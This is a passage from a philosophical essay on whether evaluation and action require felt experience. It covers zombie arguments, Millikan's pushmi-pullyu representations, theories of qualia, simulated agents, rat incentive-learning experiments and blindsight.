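This doesn't prove that a system running the calculation feels nothing, because a mathematical description can leave out properties the system has, as the mathematics of a pendulum leaves out the colour of the clock. But the objection needs only the weaker claim that the agents would respond in the same way without any feeling.

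A defender of premise 5 will probably say that these responses aren't the agents' own, because somebody else decided that energy counts as good and damage as bad. But people don't choose to find sugar pleasant or burns painful either. Those responses come from natural selection, so if an inherited standard disqualifies A and B, it seems to disqualify people too. The defender could instead use the caring sense of "own" and say that A doesn't care what happens to its gut. That is plausible, but it requires an account of caring that doesn't include feeling by definition.

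### Signals that describe and direct

A and B start with a neutral list and then weigh it, but many animal signals probably have no neutral stage. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from a grocery list, an example borrowed from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In Millikan's terms, the list is *directive* if a shopper uses it to decide what to buy, so if her bag doesn't match it, she has bought the wrong things. It is *descriptive* if she uses it to record what she has bought, so a mismatch means the list is wrong. Millikan argues that some representations are both at once, and names them after the pushmi-pullyu, a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

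When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call is descriptive because it works properly only if there is food where she is, and directive because its function is to bring the chicks there to eat. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that the call leads directly to the chick's running, without the chick first forming a belief about the food, consulting its desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion. A honeybee's dance also both indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan calls representations that are descriptive and directive at once "pushmi-pullyu representations". If a bee marks the nectar on a map in its head and only ever uses the mark to fly to that place, she counts the mark as one too.

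Millikan argues that these representations are more primitive than a description combined with a command. An animal that has the two separately must be able to combine them by reasoning, which a chick doesn't need to do. The Planner in the forum essay, by contrast, starts with neutral facts and then looks for a motive. If Millikan is right, only a fairly sophisticated animal represents neutral facts, so simpler animals never face the regress.

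Millikan explains what a signal describes and directs by its function. A signal's function is roughly the effect of earlier signals of the same kind that explains why animals still produce them. This account doesn't involve feeling. It also allows for mistakes, since a hen that calls where there is no food has produced a signal that can't perform its function. Millikan treats desires similarly, as representations whose function is to help bring about what they represent, so a desire that felt like nothing would fit her definition.

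However, a chick's response to the call may be too much like a reflex to satisfy premise 4. And some feelings, such as thirst, may be pushmi-pullyu representations. Millikan's account therefore shows that a signal can both describe and direct for reasons that don't depend on how it feels, but not that experience has no role. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe and direct, then theories like Millikan's imply that all representations do. This would remove her contrast between pushmi-pullyu representations and representations of neutral facts, but it wouldn't give feeling any role in the theory.

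### Why feel and then do?

In *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*, Harnad asks why animals have a disposition to feel and then to act, instead of just a disposition to act. He is answering Krisztian Gabris, who had suggested that a robot with its hand in a fire would keep doing what it was doing because its damage signals wouldn't hurt. A person would pull her hand away because of the pain.

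Harnad agrees that this explanation feels right. But our ancestors survived because they withdrew their hands, and for that purpose the pain looks like "a superfluous extra step". Hearts beat and pupils respond to light because this helps animals survive, and nobody has to feel a motive for either. One might answer that only voluntary actions need feeling, but Harnad thinks the difference between voluntary and involuntary actions is what needs explaining.

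Harnad doesn't think learning explains it either. Good food gives an animal energy and toxic food makes it ill, and these effects could correct its behaviour whether or not it felt them, as they do with A and B. Even crude robots can learn to withdraw a damaged limb, and he thinks they are as unlikely as a toaster to feel anything.

But he doubts that a robot could lack feelings if nobody could tell it apart from a human being over a whole lifetime, although he can't say why it would need them. He is therefore asking for an explanation of why feeling is needed, not offering a counterexample to the claim that it is. The laws of nature might make feeling necessary even if nobody ever finds out why.

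### The zombie argument

The zombie argument aims to provide a counterexample. A zombie is a physical copy of a person that has no feelings. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* specifies that it lives under the same physical laws as we do. The general argument is that we can conceive of such a being without contradiction, that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, and that zombies are therefore possible. If they are, the physical facts don't guarantee that anybody has experiences.

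The woman with the fruit could have a zombie twin, which would bite into the fruit, call it delicious and take another bite. If the twin's responses were its own, agents would not, in principle, need experience to form their own responses. Someone who thinks they do need it, and who uses the caring sense, could reply that the twin only behaves as if it cared.

We can also doubt that whatever we can conceive is possible. Someone who has never seen the proof that it's impossible can imagine squaring a circle with a ruler and compass. Robert Kirk, the philosopher who first called these beings zombies, holds that we can infer that something is possible from conceiving of it only if we don't already know that it's impossible. In *Zapping the Zombies*, he acknowledges that the idea of zombies seems to make sense, but he thinks closer examination reveals a contradiction.

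The argument also creates a problem for anyone who uses it against premise 5. If physical processes fully explain why the twin takes another bite, the same processes seem to explain why the woman does. Her pleasure would have no effect on what she did, so even we wouldn't use experience. A and B don't raise this problem, because they aren't physical copies of anyone.

### Evolution and feeling

*The value of consciousness* accepts that unconscious systems could in principle signal value, and that calling experience a signal of value doesn't yet show that the feeling matters. But it treats unfelt signals of value as a merely logical possibility, and argues that evolution used feeling in our world.

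The reply reasonably defends the claim that people use experience to evaluate things. Squid can move by squirting water, but that doesn't show that fish swim without using their tails. Similarly, the arithmetic that leads A to eat or refuse a fruit doesn't show that people choose fruit without using their feelings.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that unfelt versions are impossible under the actual laws of nature, which would make experience necessary in nature. The argument from history doesn't support this claim, because evolution could have taken a different path under the same laws, for example if different animals had survived an ancient extinction. The defence of the weaker claim is also incomplete. We can see a fish's tail push against the water, but a critic can accept that people have feelings when they choose and still ask whether those feelings help produce the choice.

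### Feeling as the evaluating process

Harnad describes a sequence from injury to pain to withdrawal, as though pain were a separate step that evolution could have left out. Thomas Clark argues in *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) that experience is identical to certain brain processes that carry information and control behaviour, so it is not a separate step. If so, asking why those processes come with experience is like asking why lightning comes with an electrical discharge.

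The philosopher David Chalmers says that experience "arises from" physical processes and that explaining it therefore requires an extra ingredient. Clark objects that this already assumes that the experience and the process are two things. He quotes the philosopher David Cole, who argued similarly that someone who imagines a system with the right functional organisation but no experience is only supposing that functionalism is false, which isn't an argument against it.

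This also answers Harnad's comparison with the heart. Clark says that heartbeats and digestion needn't involve conscious processes because neither requires an animal to represent complicated surroundings, balance several motives or consider what might happen later, whereas choosing food often does.

Clark argues for the identity mainly on grounds of simplicity, and admits that it isn't obvious and that further research could count against it. He also has to explain why an experience seems to have a nature of its own, beyond anything it does. He suggests that red is just one position in a range of contrasting colours. He thinks that if Mary had grown up in a room where everything was red, she would have had no concept of red until she saw other colours. This is plausible for colours but less so for pain. Someone who had been in severe pain all her life would presumably still suffer, even if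 she had never felt anything else.

If Clark is right that the relevant processes are the same thing as experience, no possible agent could have them without it. If we also make the large assumption that no agent could form its own responses without those particular processes, then experience is needed in principle. Clark recommends keeping an open mind about whether frogs and horseflies have experiences, and perhaps A and B have a very simple kind too. If they don't, then some evaluation and learning can happen without experience, and anyone who says experience is needed has to explain why A's and B's responses aren't their own.

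Even if this assumption is correct, the identity makes premise 5 much less interesting. We could replace the word "experience" with the name of the brain process without weakening the argument. Clark accepts that consciousness has no causal role beyond that of the functions it consists in, so feeling would add nothing to the evaluation.

### Kirk's argument against zombies

Kirk once thought that zombies refuted functionalism, but he later rejected that idea. In *Zombies and Consciousness*, a book that Hauser (2006) reviews under the same title, Kirk tries to show that zombies are impossible.

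According to Kirk, anyone who conceives of zombies must think of experiences as by-products that physical processes cause but that have no physical effects. Otherwise, removing the experiences would change what the body does. He compares these by-products to coloured patterns that a zombie's visual brain processes might produce on the soles of his feet if the laws of nature in his world changed. The patterns could match the brain processes exactly, but the zombie would never notice or think about them. Kirk argues that if our experiences were related to our brains in the same way, we couldn't notice or compare them either. Since we can, he concludes that this view of experience contradicts itself. According to Metapsychology's *Zombies and Consciousness*, he calls the underlying mistake the "jacket fallacy" because it treats consciousness as something we could strip off a person while leaving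 everything else in place.

A defender of zombies could answer that patterns on the feet are a poor comparison because they aren't experiences, and perhaps having an experience already involves being aware of it, even if it has no effect on the brain. This answer avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't explain how the woman's taste of the fruit could have anything to do with her saying that she enjoyed it.

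Kirk also gives a positive account of what makes a system conscious. It must be able to collect and keep information, interpret it, assess its situation, have goals, choose between different actions, and control its behaviour accordingly. He calls this set of abilities the "basic package" and a system that has it a "decider". The information has to be *for* the system, meaning that it doesn't merely get inside but can be used by the system itself.

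To Kirk, the basic package doesn't seem enough for experience, because a decider might control its behaviour with perceptual information it isn't conscious of. He therefore adds a condition he calls *direct activity*. Incoming information must give the system new abilities almost immediately, and must affect interpretation and decision-making whether or not it is relevant to the system's current goals.

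Kirk illustrates the condition with a cat that sees a mouse nearby and hears a dog approaching from far away. The sight and the sound strike her differently, which lets her base her decisions on them as they arrive. She may give up on the mouse because of the dog. Kirk asks how the sound could help change her goals unless she were conscious, and concludes that there must be something it is like for her to hear it. He therefore holds that a zombie that met all these conditions would be a contradiction.

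Hauser was convinced by the argument about the feet, but found it "powerfully unclear" why Kirk's conditions, or any others like them, had to produce experience. His doubt seems right. A phone interrupts whatever its owner is watching to show an incoming call, and presumably feels nothing. The phone has no goals and makes no choices, so it isn't a counterexample to Kirk. But it isn't clear why an interruption should become a feeling if the system being interrupted has goals and makes choices.

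Even if Kirk's argument succeeds, it could show that experience is needed in principle only if an agent's own responses require direct activity as well as the basic package. His account makes that requirement questionable. A decider without direct activity would still assess its situation and choose between actions in light of its goals, and many people would call its choices its own. Anyone using Kirk's argument to defend premise 5 would have to explain what those choices lack.

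### Qualia as labels

Qualia may have a function that isn't mainly about responding to things. Dessalles and Zalla (1996), in *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, propose that qualia are labels. The look, smell and feel of a situation label it so that an animal can tell it apart from other situations, while pleasure and pain label it as good or bad. To a frog, all flies look the same, so it can't learn which ones are worth eating. An animal with more detailed labels could learn to avoid one kind and still eat the others.

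Labels can also show where information came from. People tend to treat a vivid, detailed mental picture as a memory of something that happened, and a vaguer one as something they imagined. A woman who remembers the juice running down her chin has some reason to think she ate the fruit rather than just read about it.

Computers do this sort of labelling without any apparent need for feeling. A file can carry a header that identifies it as a picture or a text. Dessalles and Zalla argue that the brain can't use headers because each stage of processing transforms the information it receives. A stage that detects edges takes in points of light and puts out lines, so a header attached to the points would be lost. They suggest that the brain instead links the features of an object through groups of neurons firing in time with one another. But this seems to raise Harnad's question again of why synchronised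 firing has to feel like anything if it can keep the features together and show where they came from.

Dessalles and Zalla answer that experience fits the task of telling things apart too well to be a by-product. The vowels "a", "i" and "u" sound very different to us, and acoustic measurements show that they are about as far apart as human vowels can be. In general, people experience differences between the colours and sounds they can easily tell apart. Dessalles and Zalla think this would be surprising if experience played no part in distinguishing them. However, we would expect the same match if brain processes distinguished the colours and sounds and different processes caused different experiences, so the match doesn't show that experience helps to distinguish them.

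If they are right about sensory qualities, the taste of a fruit helps the eater recognise it and remember having eaten it. That could be essential to forming a response, but the label "tastes like this" doesn't favour eating the fruit over refusing it. For that, the eater would need a label that marks the fruit as good or bad, which again raises the question of whether evaluation has to be felt.

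### Whether there are any qualia

Qualia can't have any function if they don't exist. Manzotti and Perconti (2026), in *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, reject qualia only in a narrow sense, close to the one Dennett attacked. They accept that people have experiences and that these differ in quality. Premise 5 uses "experience" in this broader sense, so their conclusion doesn't refute it.

An argument from Manzotti and Perconti still creates difficulties for a defender of qualia. They argue that if a quale affects what someone does, it is part of the causal organisation of her body, and calling it an ineffable inner property adds nothing to the explanation. If it has no effect, it can't explain anything she does. They mention the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Scientists can study how it moves, senses chemicals and learns without referring to a quale of saltiness.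 Manzotti and Perconti acknowledge that this doesn't show the worm has no experience.

The same choice applies to pleasure. A defender of premise 5 has to say what the woman's pleasure does when she bites the fruit. If the defender says it ranks the fruit above others and makes her more likely to eat it again, a critic will point out that A's and B's scores do the same. If the defender says it does something no unfelt process could do, they have to say what that is.

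Manzotti and Perconti's own view of perception fits the argument better. They think that seeing the yellow of a banana is a physical relation between the banana's surface and a living body, and that the brain doesn't need to make an inner copy of the yellow. If so, experience relates the object to the subject, much as premises 3 and 5 require. But A also has a physical relation to the fruit, through its sensors and gut. So even if experience is a relation, we still don't know which relations are experiences, or whether an agent could evaluate things without experience.

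### Artificial agents as test cases

*The value of consciousness* denies that simple reward-learning programs care about their rewards. It also says that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, probably do not have experiences. It assumes that a conscious system must be sensitive to its own states as well as to the world, and that this is what allows it to care about them.

We could add such sensitivity to A by having it track how reliable its weights are and rely less on those that often lead to mistakes. Most people would still doubt that A cared about the fruit. Perhaps caring requires a richer kind of self-monitoring, but the paper doesn't give the details. Until someone does, the claim that these programs don't care is plausible, but we can't use it to show that unfelt evaluation differs from caring.

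In *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, Pae (2026) built a program that separates predicting what is good for the body from acting on the prediction. A simulated agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid. Its "body" is a single number that tends to improve near the top of the grid and get worse near the bottom. The agent's observations become more reliable towards the right. The agent receives no reward, but it learns to predict how each move would affect its body. Another component, which Pae calls *conation*, trains it to favour the moves with the best predicted effects.

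With conation, the agent typically spent 69 per cent of its time in the top-right ninth of the grid during the last 50 training runs, and 2.2 per cent at the bottom. Without it, the figures were 38.4 and 14.6 per cent, although the agent still learned to predict the effects on its body. This illustrates premise 3, because accurate information about the body influenced behaviour much less when nothing connected it to action. But the connection was a term in the training formula that penalised the agent for departing from the moves its predictions favoured. The simulator also supplied the correct answers from which the agent learned those predictions.

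The agent also has what Pae calls a "perspective", a slowly changing internal state that depends partly on what has happened to its body. After a simulated shock to the body, this state stayed different for some time and changed how the agent processed identical inputs. A bad oyster can similarly change how someone sees the next plate of seafood, though that change usually includes a feeling of disgust. Pae's measurements show only that numbers inside the program changed, and Pae doesn't claim that the agent is conscious.

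Suvorov (2026), in *Qualia as control-theoretic constructs for autonomous agents*, describes a controller for self-driving cars in the language of qualia. The controller combines information about a traffic situation into a single point on a kind of map, where safe driving corresponds to attractors. The point's position and movement indicate how dangerous the situation is becoming and what the car should do. Suvorov tested the controller in a driving simulator with a parked vehicle blocking the view, and it reduced collisions by 29.6 per cent in the hardest situations.

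Suvorov says that the map indicates qualia (not that it consists of them) if it belongs to an entity that exists in the machine's body and whose evaluating processes are distinct from the data they evaluate. But Suvorov stipulates that there is such an entity without testing for one. The controller would prevent just as many collisions if the car contained only the map and the program that uses it.

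## Learning what a food is worth by tasting it: experiments on rats

Agents A and B corrected their weights only after eating the fruit and measuring its effects. Rats often have a similar limitation, and the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine think it shows what pleasure and disgust are for.

Dickinson and Balleine ask how hunger gets a rat to press a lever for food. Hunger is a condition of the body, while pressing the lever depends on knowing that it brings food and on how much the rat values that food. *An Interface Problem*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their 1994 complaint that researchers had no agreed account of how hunger and thirst control even such simple actions. They answer that a rat has to learn how good a food is when it's hungry by eating that food while hungry, which they call *incentive learning*. On this account, hunger alone doesn't raise the food's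 value.

Dickinson illustrates the idea with a story about a holiday in Sicily, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes retells in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on LessWrong. Dickinson ate some watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening, and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the melons, and when he put a piece in his mouth, he gagged. He had evidently become averse to watermelon overnight, but the aversion didn't stop him from going to look for some. Byrnes thinks that once Dickinson had tasted it again, he wouldn't have gone looking for more.

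### Sucrose and illness

Dickinson and his colleagues had already made rats ill in a similar way in a 1981 experiment, described in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then repeatedly let them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats came to eat fewer pellets and also pressed the lever less. But they had tasted the pellets again after the first illness, so either the illness or the later tasting could have made them press less.

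Balleine and Dickinson separated these explanations in 1991. Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sucrose solution. Some received the injection immediately afterwards, and others received it after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion to the sucrose. Before the final test, some rats in each condition drank sucrose again and the rest had only water. During the test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about sucrose by pressing it. *Preference vs Aversion*, another set of slides, lists the four groups.

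| Injection | Drink before the test | Lever pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sucrose | Reduced |
| Immediate | Water | Not reduced |
| Delayed | Sucrose | Not reduced |
| Delayed | Water | Not reduced |

The rats that became ill immediately and then had only water are like Dickinson on his way to the stalls. They kept working for a drink that they would have rejected. Rats had to taste the sucrose again before they pressed less. If the illness had simply taught them that sickness follows sucrose, one pairing should have been enough to reduce their pressing.

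### Hunger and thirst

In 1992, Balleine tested whether the same is true of hunger. According to *Animal emotion*, he trained well-fed rats to press a lever for one of two unfamiliar foods, high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then deprived some rats of food and tested them all without giving any rewards. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had previously eaten the new food while hungry did adjust their pressing to their hunger.

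The effect also occurs in the other direction. In the 1995 study *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets. When they were no longer hungry, they kept pressing as before unless they had eaten the pellets while not hungry between training and test. The size of the effect depended on how much training they had received, perhaps partly because a heavily trained rat can press the lever out of habit, without expecting anything in particular.

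Rats trained while hungry and tested while thirsty made a similar mistake. They had learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for dry food. When they became thirsty, they didn't favour the lever unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. (Byrnes says that his own children get grumpy when they miss a meal, and find out how much they wanted food only when they take a bite.)

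Such results depend on what the animals have already tasted. Shipley and Colwill repeated the experiment with weaker sugar water in 1996, and their thirsty rats favoured it immediately. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with a weak solution. They suggest that it tasted like plain water to the rats, which had drunk water when thirsty all their lives and so had already learned what they needed to. This explanation is plausible, but it means that an experimenter can easily think a rat has never tasted a food in a particular state, such as thirst, when it has tasted something similar enough.

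### Why pleasure and disgust might be the link

Dickinson and Balleine conclude that bodily needs control some behaviour directly but can't directly set the value of an animal's goals. The part of the mind that works out what a lever does has no access to how empty the stomach is. But hunger changes how the animal reacts to food when it eats, and illness can make a drink disgusting. If the animal notices that it enjoys the pellets or is disgusted by the sucrose, it can give the food or drink a new value and use that value the next time it plans.

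Byrnes calls this the *hedonic interface theory*, where "hedonic" means concerned with pleasure and displeasure. Dickinson and Balleine think that the arrangement frees an animal's goals from "the tyranny of primary motivation", because the animal acts on what it has learned about its reactions rather than directly on its current need. *An Interface Problem* also concludes that this is why rats and people are aware of states such as hunger and revulsion, since awareness links what they want only loosely to what their bodies need.

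The Planner in *The motivational regress* had no reason to care that its water reserves were at 3 per cent. The theory explains where such a reason comes from, and it has evidence that the forum essay lacked. The rats had learned that the lever delivered food, and a change in their bodies should have affected how much they wanted it, but they didn't act on that change until they had tasted the food.

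But the theory also assumes that the animal feels its reaction. A rat that tastes a disgusting drink opens its mouth wide and shakes its head. Its brain could register this movement, or whatever caused it, and lower the value of the drink without any feeling of disgust. Byrnes, who accepts a theory very close to Dickinson and Balleine's, describes pleasure as providing the "ground truth" for a prediction, meaning the result the brain uses to correct its guesses about how worthwhile something is. A and B's measured effects have the same role.

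Dickinson's nausea at the stalls gives the theory some support, since he felt something when his behaviour changed, and it's natural to suppose that rats do too. But the feeling and the reaction occurred together, so we can't tell from his story which of them put him off watermelon.

### Actions close to the food

Other results suggested that rats don't always have to taste the food again. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. He then made them ill after they ate one of the foods. The rats performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they hadn't tasted it again.

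Balleine and colleagues think a small plastic panel explains why their earlier results differed from Rescorla's. In their earlier apparatus, a rat had to press a lever and then push open the panel to reach the food or drink. Lever pressing changed only after the rat had tasted the food again, but panel pushing changed immediately. For example, rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but didn't open the panel. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last thing his rats did before going to the food. When Balleine's group removed the panel, lever pressing also changed immediately with hunger.

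They tested this explanation directly with sixteen thirsty rats, which had to use a lever and a chain in a fixed order to get a drink. Half the rats had to use the lever first, and the others the chain. After 15 sessions with water, the rats worked for sucrose solution for half an hour. Eight were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after the session, and the other eight were injected six hours later. The next day, when no drink was available, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less often than the others.

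Another sixteen rats had the injection immediately after the sucrose session. The next day, in a cage without the lever or chain, eight received thirty small servings of sucrose and eight received water. When tested, the rats given sucrose that day performed the first action less than the rats given water. The groups didn't differ in how often they performed the action closest to the drink, which had already fallen in both.

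One explanation is that different processes control the two actions. A lever or chain that a rat always sees just before it drinks may become a cue for the drink and encourage the rat to act. Illness removes this encouragement immediately, whereas the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned for sucrose by drinking it. Experiments that damaged the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, support this explanation. Rats with damage to its outer part were no longer influenced by cues but still responded to a change in the value of food, whereas rats with damage to its core were still influenced by cues but no longer responded to a change in value.

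Balleine had earlier suggested a simpler explanation. Perhaps illness first makes the most noticeable features of the sucrose unpleasant, and the rat associates the action closest to the drink with those features. It associates the earlier action with vaguer features, which become unpleasant only when the rat experiences them together with the noticeable ones. If this is right, the rat still has to taste the sucrose again, but it doesn't need a separate system to learn through feeling what the body has already registered.

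### Rats that wanted salt before they had enjoyed it

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the hedonic interface theory comes from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat received a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever by nothing. Pressing the levers neither produced nor prevented the squirts.

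The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when it appeared. After pairing levers with squirts at least 50 times, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe lack of salt. As far as the experimenters knew, the rats had never been short of salt before.

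The next day the researchers presented the levers without any squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. They hadn't yet tasted the strong salt solution in their new state, so they couldn't have learned from experience that it had become pleasant.

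Later that day the rats did receive the salt solution, and they licked their lips and paws as rats do when they taste something good. These reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. That night they drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with fewer than 3 normally. When their salt levels had recovered several days later, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

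If rats stored only a single value for each lever, the salt lever would have stayed repulsive until they had some better experience with it. Robinson and Berridge propose instead that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction each time the cue appears. In a simplified form, their formula is

V = r + log κ + γV′

Here V is the cue's current attraction, r is its learned value, and V′ is the value of what the rat expects next, which γ discounts for the delay. The factor κ represents the current state of the brain's reward circuits. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and the rat expects nothing else. In the normal state κ is 1, and since log 1 is 0, the attraction is −2. If lack of salt raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the attraction rises to about 1 and the rat approaches.

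If κ had applied equally to every cue, the sugar lever would have become more attractive too, but it didn't. Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats must therefore have remembered that the other lever predicted a salty taste, as well as how bad it had been. Their brains could then combine the expected taste with the new need for salt.

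### How the results might fit together

The salt rats behaved as if they knew that salt would be good, while the lever-pressing rats behaved as if they didn't know that food would be good when they were hungry. But the tasks differed, because the salt rats approached a cue and the lever-pressing rats worked to get food. Dayan and Berridge suggest that working for a food may depend on remembering how good it was, whereas how attractive a cue is can change as soon as the body's state does.

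They also consider whether the kind of change matters. Lack of salt may act directly on the brain circuits that evaluate salt, but an aversion caused by illness has to compete with everything the animal has already learned about a food. After long training, the animal may also expect only something vague, such as "juicy pleasant food". An aversion to watermelon might then have no effect until the animal encountered one.

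Byrnes gives a more detailed account, based on how far ahead different predictions reach. He divides the brain roughly into a part that learns and a part that contains inborn rules, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part makes a general prediction about whether a plan is worth pursuing and many narrower predictions about the body, for example that salt is about to arrive in the mouth. The inborn part receives these predictions and has a rule to the effect that, if the body lacks salt and salt is about to arrive, whatever the animal is doing is worth pursuing.

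He thinks the narrow predictions fade very quickly with delay and distraction. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew, so the prediction of salt was strong enough to trigger the rule. In the other experiments, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the food and open a flap. While it was pressing, only the general prediction, which came from earlier experience, reached that far ahead. The rat's brain contained both the plan to get the food and the inborn rule that made the food valuable, but nothing connected them. This also explains why Dickinson felt sick at the stalls and not when he set out.

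In an older experiment, rats that lacked salt for the first time pressed a lever more if they had received salt water during training, which appears to contradict this account. But Dickinson and Nicholas showed in 1983 that this happened even when pressing the lever hadn't produced the salt water. In Byrnes's simplified description, one group of rats pressed a lever to open a door to salt water, while a door to plain water sometimes opened by itself. For the other group, the lever opened the door to plain water, and the salt water became available by itself. When the rats lacked salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. They were probably excited by a place where they expected salt, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do there.

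Byrnes's account fits these results well, but he doesn't claim that they prove it. Salt may differ from other foods because a serious lack of it can kill an animal before it has time to learn. He also doubts that the rats were as inexperienced as Robinson and Berridge believed. They may sometimes have eaten slightly salty feed while slightly short of salt, and generalised from that. He thinks this is less likely than the inborn rule, but the weak sugar water shows it's a reasonable worry.

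### Contact with food and the feeling of it

The experiment on illness is close to a laboratory version of the woman and her fruit. All the rats that became ill immediately had learned that the lever brought sucrose, but only those that tasted sucrose again stopped working for it. So to respond appropriately, they needed contact with the food as well as knowledge of what the action would bring.

The sucrose presumably tasted disgusting to the rats, but contact with it also gave them information about how their bodies now reacted to it. The other rats lacked both the feeling and the information, so Block's criticism of arguments about the function of consciousness applies here.

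A small change to agent A would make it behave like Balleine's rats. Suppose A stores separate values for pellets when it is full and when it is hungry, and the hungry value starts as a copy of the full one. If A has eaten pellets only when full and measured a benefit of 1, it will work no harder for them when it becomes hungry. After it eats one while hungry and measures a benefit of 5, it can raise the hungry value and work harder. If we also gave A a built-in rule to approach any sign of salt when its salt is low, it would approach a salt lever without having benefited from salt before. The program would reproduce both patterns of behaviour, so we can't infer from the patterns alone that feeling plays a role.

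In the salt experiment, the rats can't have approached the lever because they remembered enjoying the strong salt solution, since they had only ever found it disgusting. They might still have felt pleasure when they saw the lever. More than 80 per cent of them licked their lips or paws while it was out, before any salt had arrived. But *Evolving Concepts* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes conscious feelings from unconscious core processes, and puts words such as "liking" in quotation marks to keep the two apart. The licking is evidence of "liking" in this sense, which may or may not be felt.

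The salt rats also don't clearly fail the requirement that a response be the agent's own. A defender of premise 4 might exclude their response because, if Byrnes is right, they followed an inborn rule about salt. But incentive learning depends on inborn reactions too. The lever-pressing rats' responses are more their own only in the sense that more of the rats' own history shaped them.

To test whether the feeling matters, an experimenter would have to see whether rats stop pressing the lever when they register the taste of sucrose and their reaction to it but feel neither. Nobody knows how to tell whether a rat is in that condition, whereas people can at least report what they experience.

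## Blindsight: perceiving objects without visual experience

Unlike rats, people can report what they experience. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet can guess with surprising accuracy what is there. Psychologists call this *blindsight*. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, receives most of the signals from the eyes. Each side of the brain deals with the opposite half of the visual field, so damage on one side affects sight on the other.

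If a researcher flashes something in the blind area and asks what it was, the patient says there was nothing. But some patients do much better than chance when they have to guess. According to Block, they can often tell where an object is, whether it is moving, and whether a pattern of lines is horizontal or vertical. Some also shape their hands correctly to grasp something they say they can't see. These patients seem to have information about objects without any visual experience of them, so what they can't do might reveal what the experience is for.

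### Helen and DB

The best-known patient, DB, became famous because of earlier work on a rhesus monkey called Helen. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had removed her primary visual cortex, and a year later she still seemed completely blind. Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, knew that frogs see using an evolutionarily older pathway from the eyes to the midbrain, which was intact in Helen. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes how he played with her and offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and within a week she was touching a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, although she stumbled as if in the dark when she was frightened.

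Helen's sight was still far from normal. In a commentary published with Block's paper, Humphrey wrote that she showed no sign of recognising a carrot, another monkey or Humphrey himself by sight, and that she couldn't tell a circle from a triangle. Soon after she learned to reach for a light, she also reached for sounds. Humphrey took this to mean that she noticed the light without having any sensation, so a light and a sound were much the same to her. That is possible, but a monkey can't confirm it. Block pointed out that the operation had left a little of her visual cortex, and suggested that she might simply have been seeing. Humphrey replied that this remnant could have served only a small patch at the edge of one eye's view, whereas Helen always looked straight at things.

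Weiskrantz then tried a new approach with DB, who had lost part of his visual cortex when surgeons removed a growth. (Humphrey says the damage was on the left side of his brain, but Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), reports Weiskrantz's own statement that it was on the right.) DB insisted that he saw nothing in one half of his visual field. Weiskrantz persuaded him, despite his protests, to guess what he would be seeing there if he could see. To his own great surprise, DB could guess where objects were, tell an X from an O, and distinguish lines at different angles.

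Researchers have studied the patient GY even more thoroughly. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of his left primary visual cortex, and he remembers walking into lamp-posts as a boy. In some tests he can tell which way something is moving on effectively 100 per cent of trials. In another test, a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals, and he was very good at choosing the right interval while reporting no awareness of the disc.

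### The thirsty patient

In 1986 the psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that if a patient with blindsight were thirsty and some water stood where he reports seeing nothing, he would make no move to pick it up. Many writers have repeated the example, but it seems to be an illustration rather than an experimental result. Block says that Marcel "observed" this, but adds that readers must allow him some "poetic license", because these patients don't seem to see shapes well enough to pick out a glass. He doesn't describe any test in which someone put water beside a thirsty patient.

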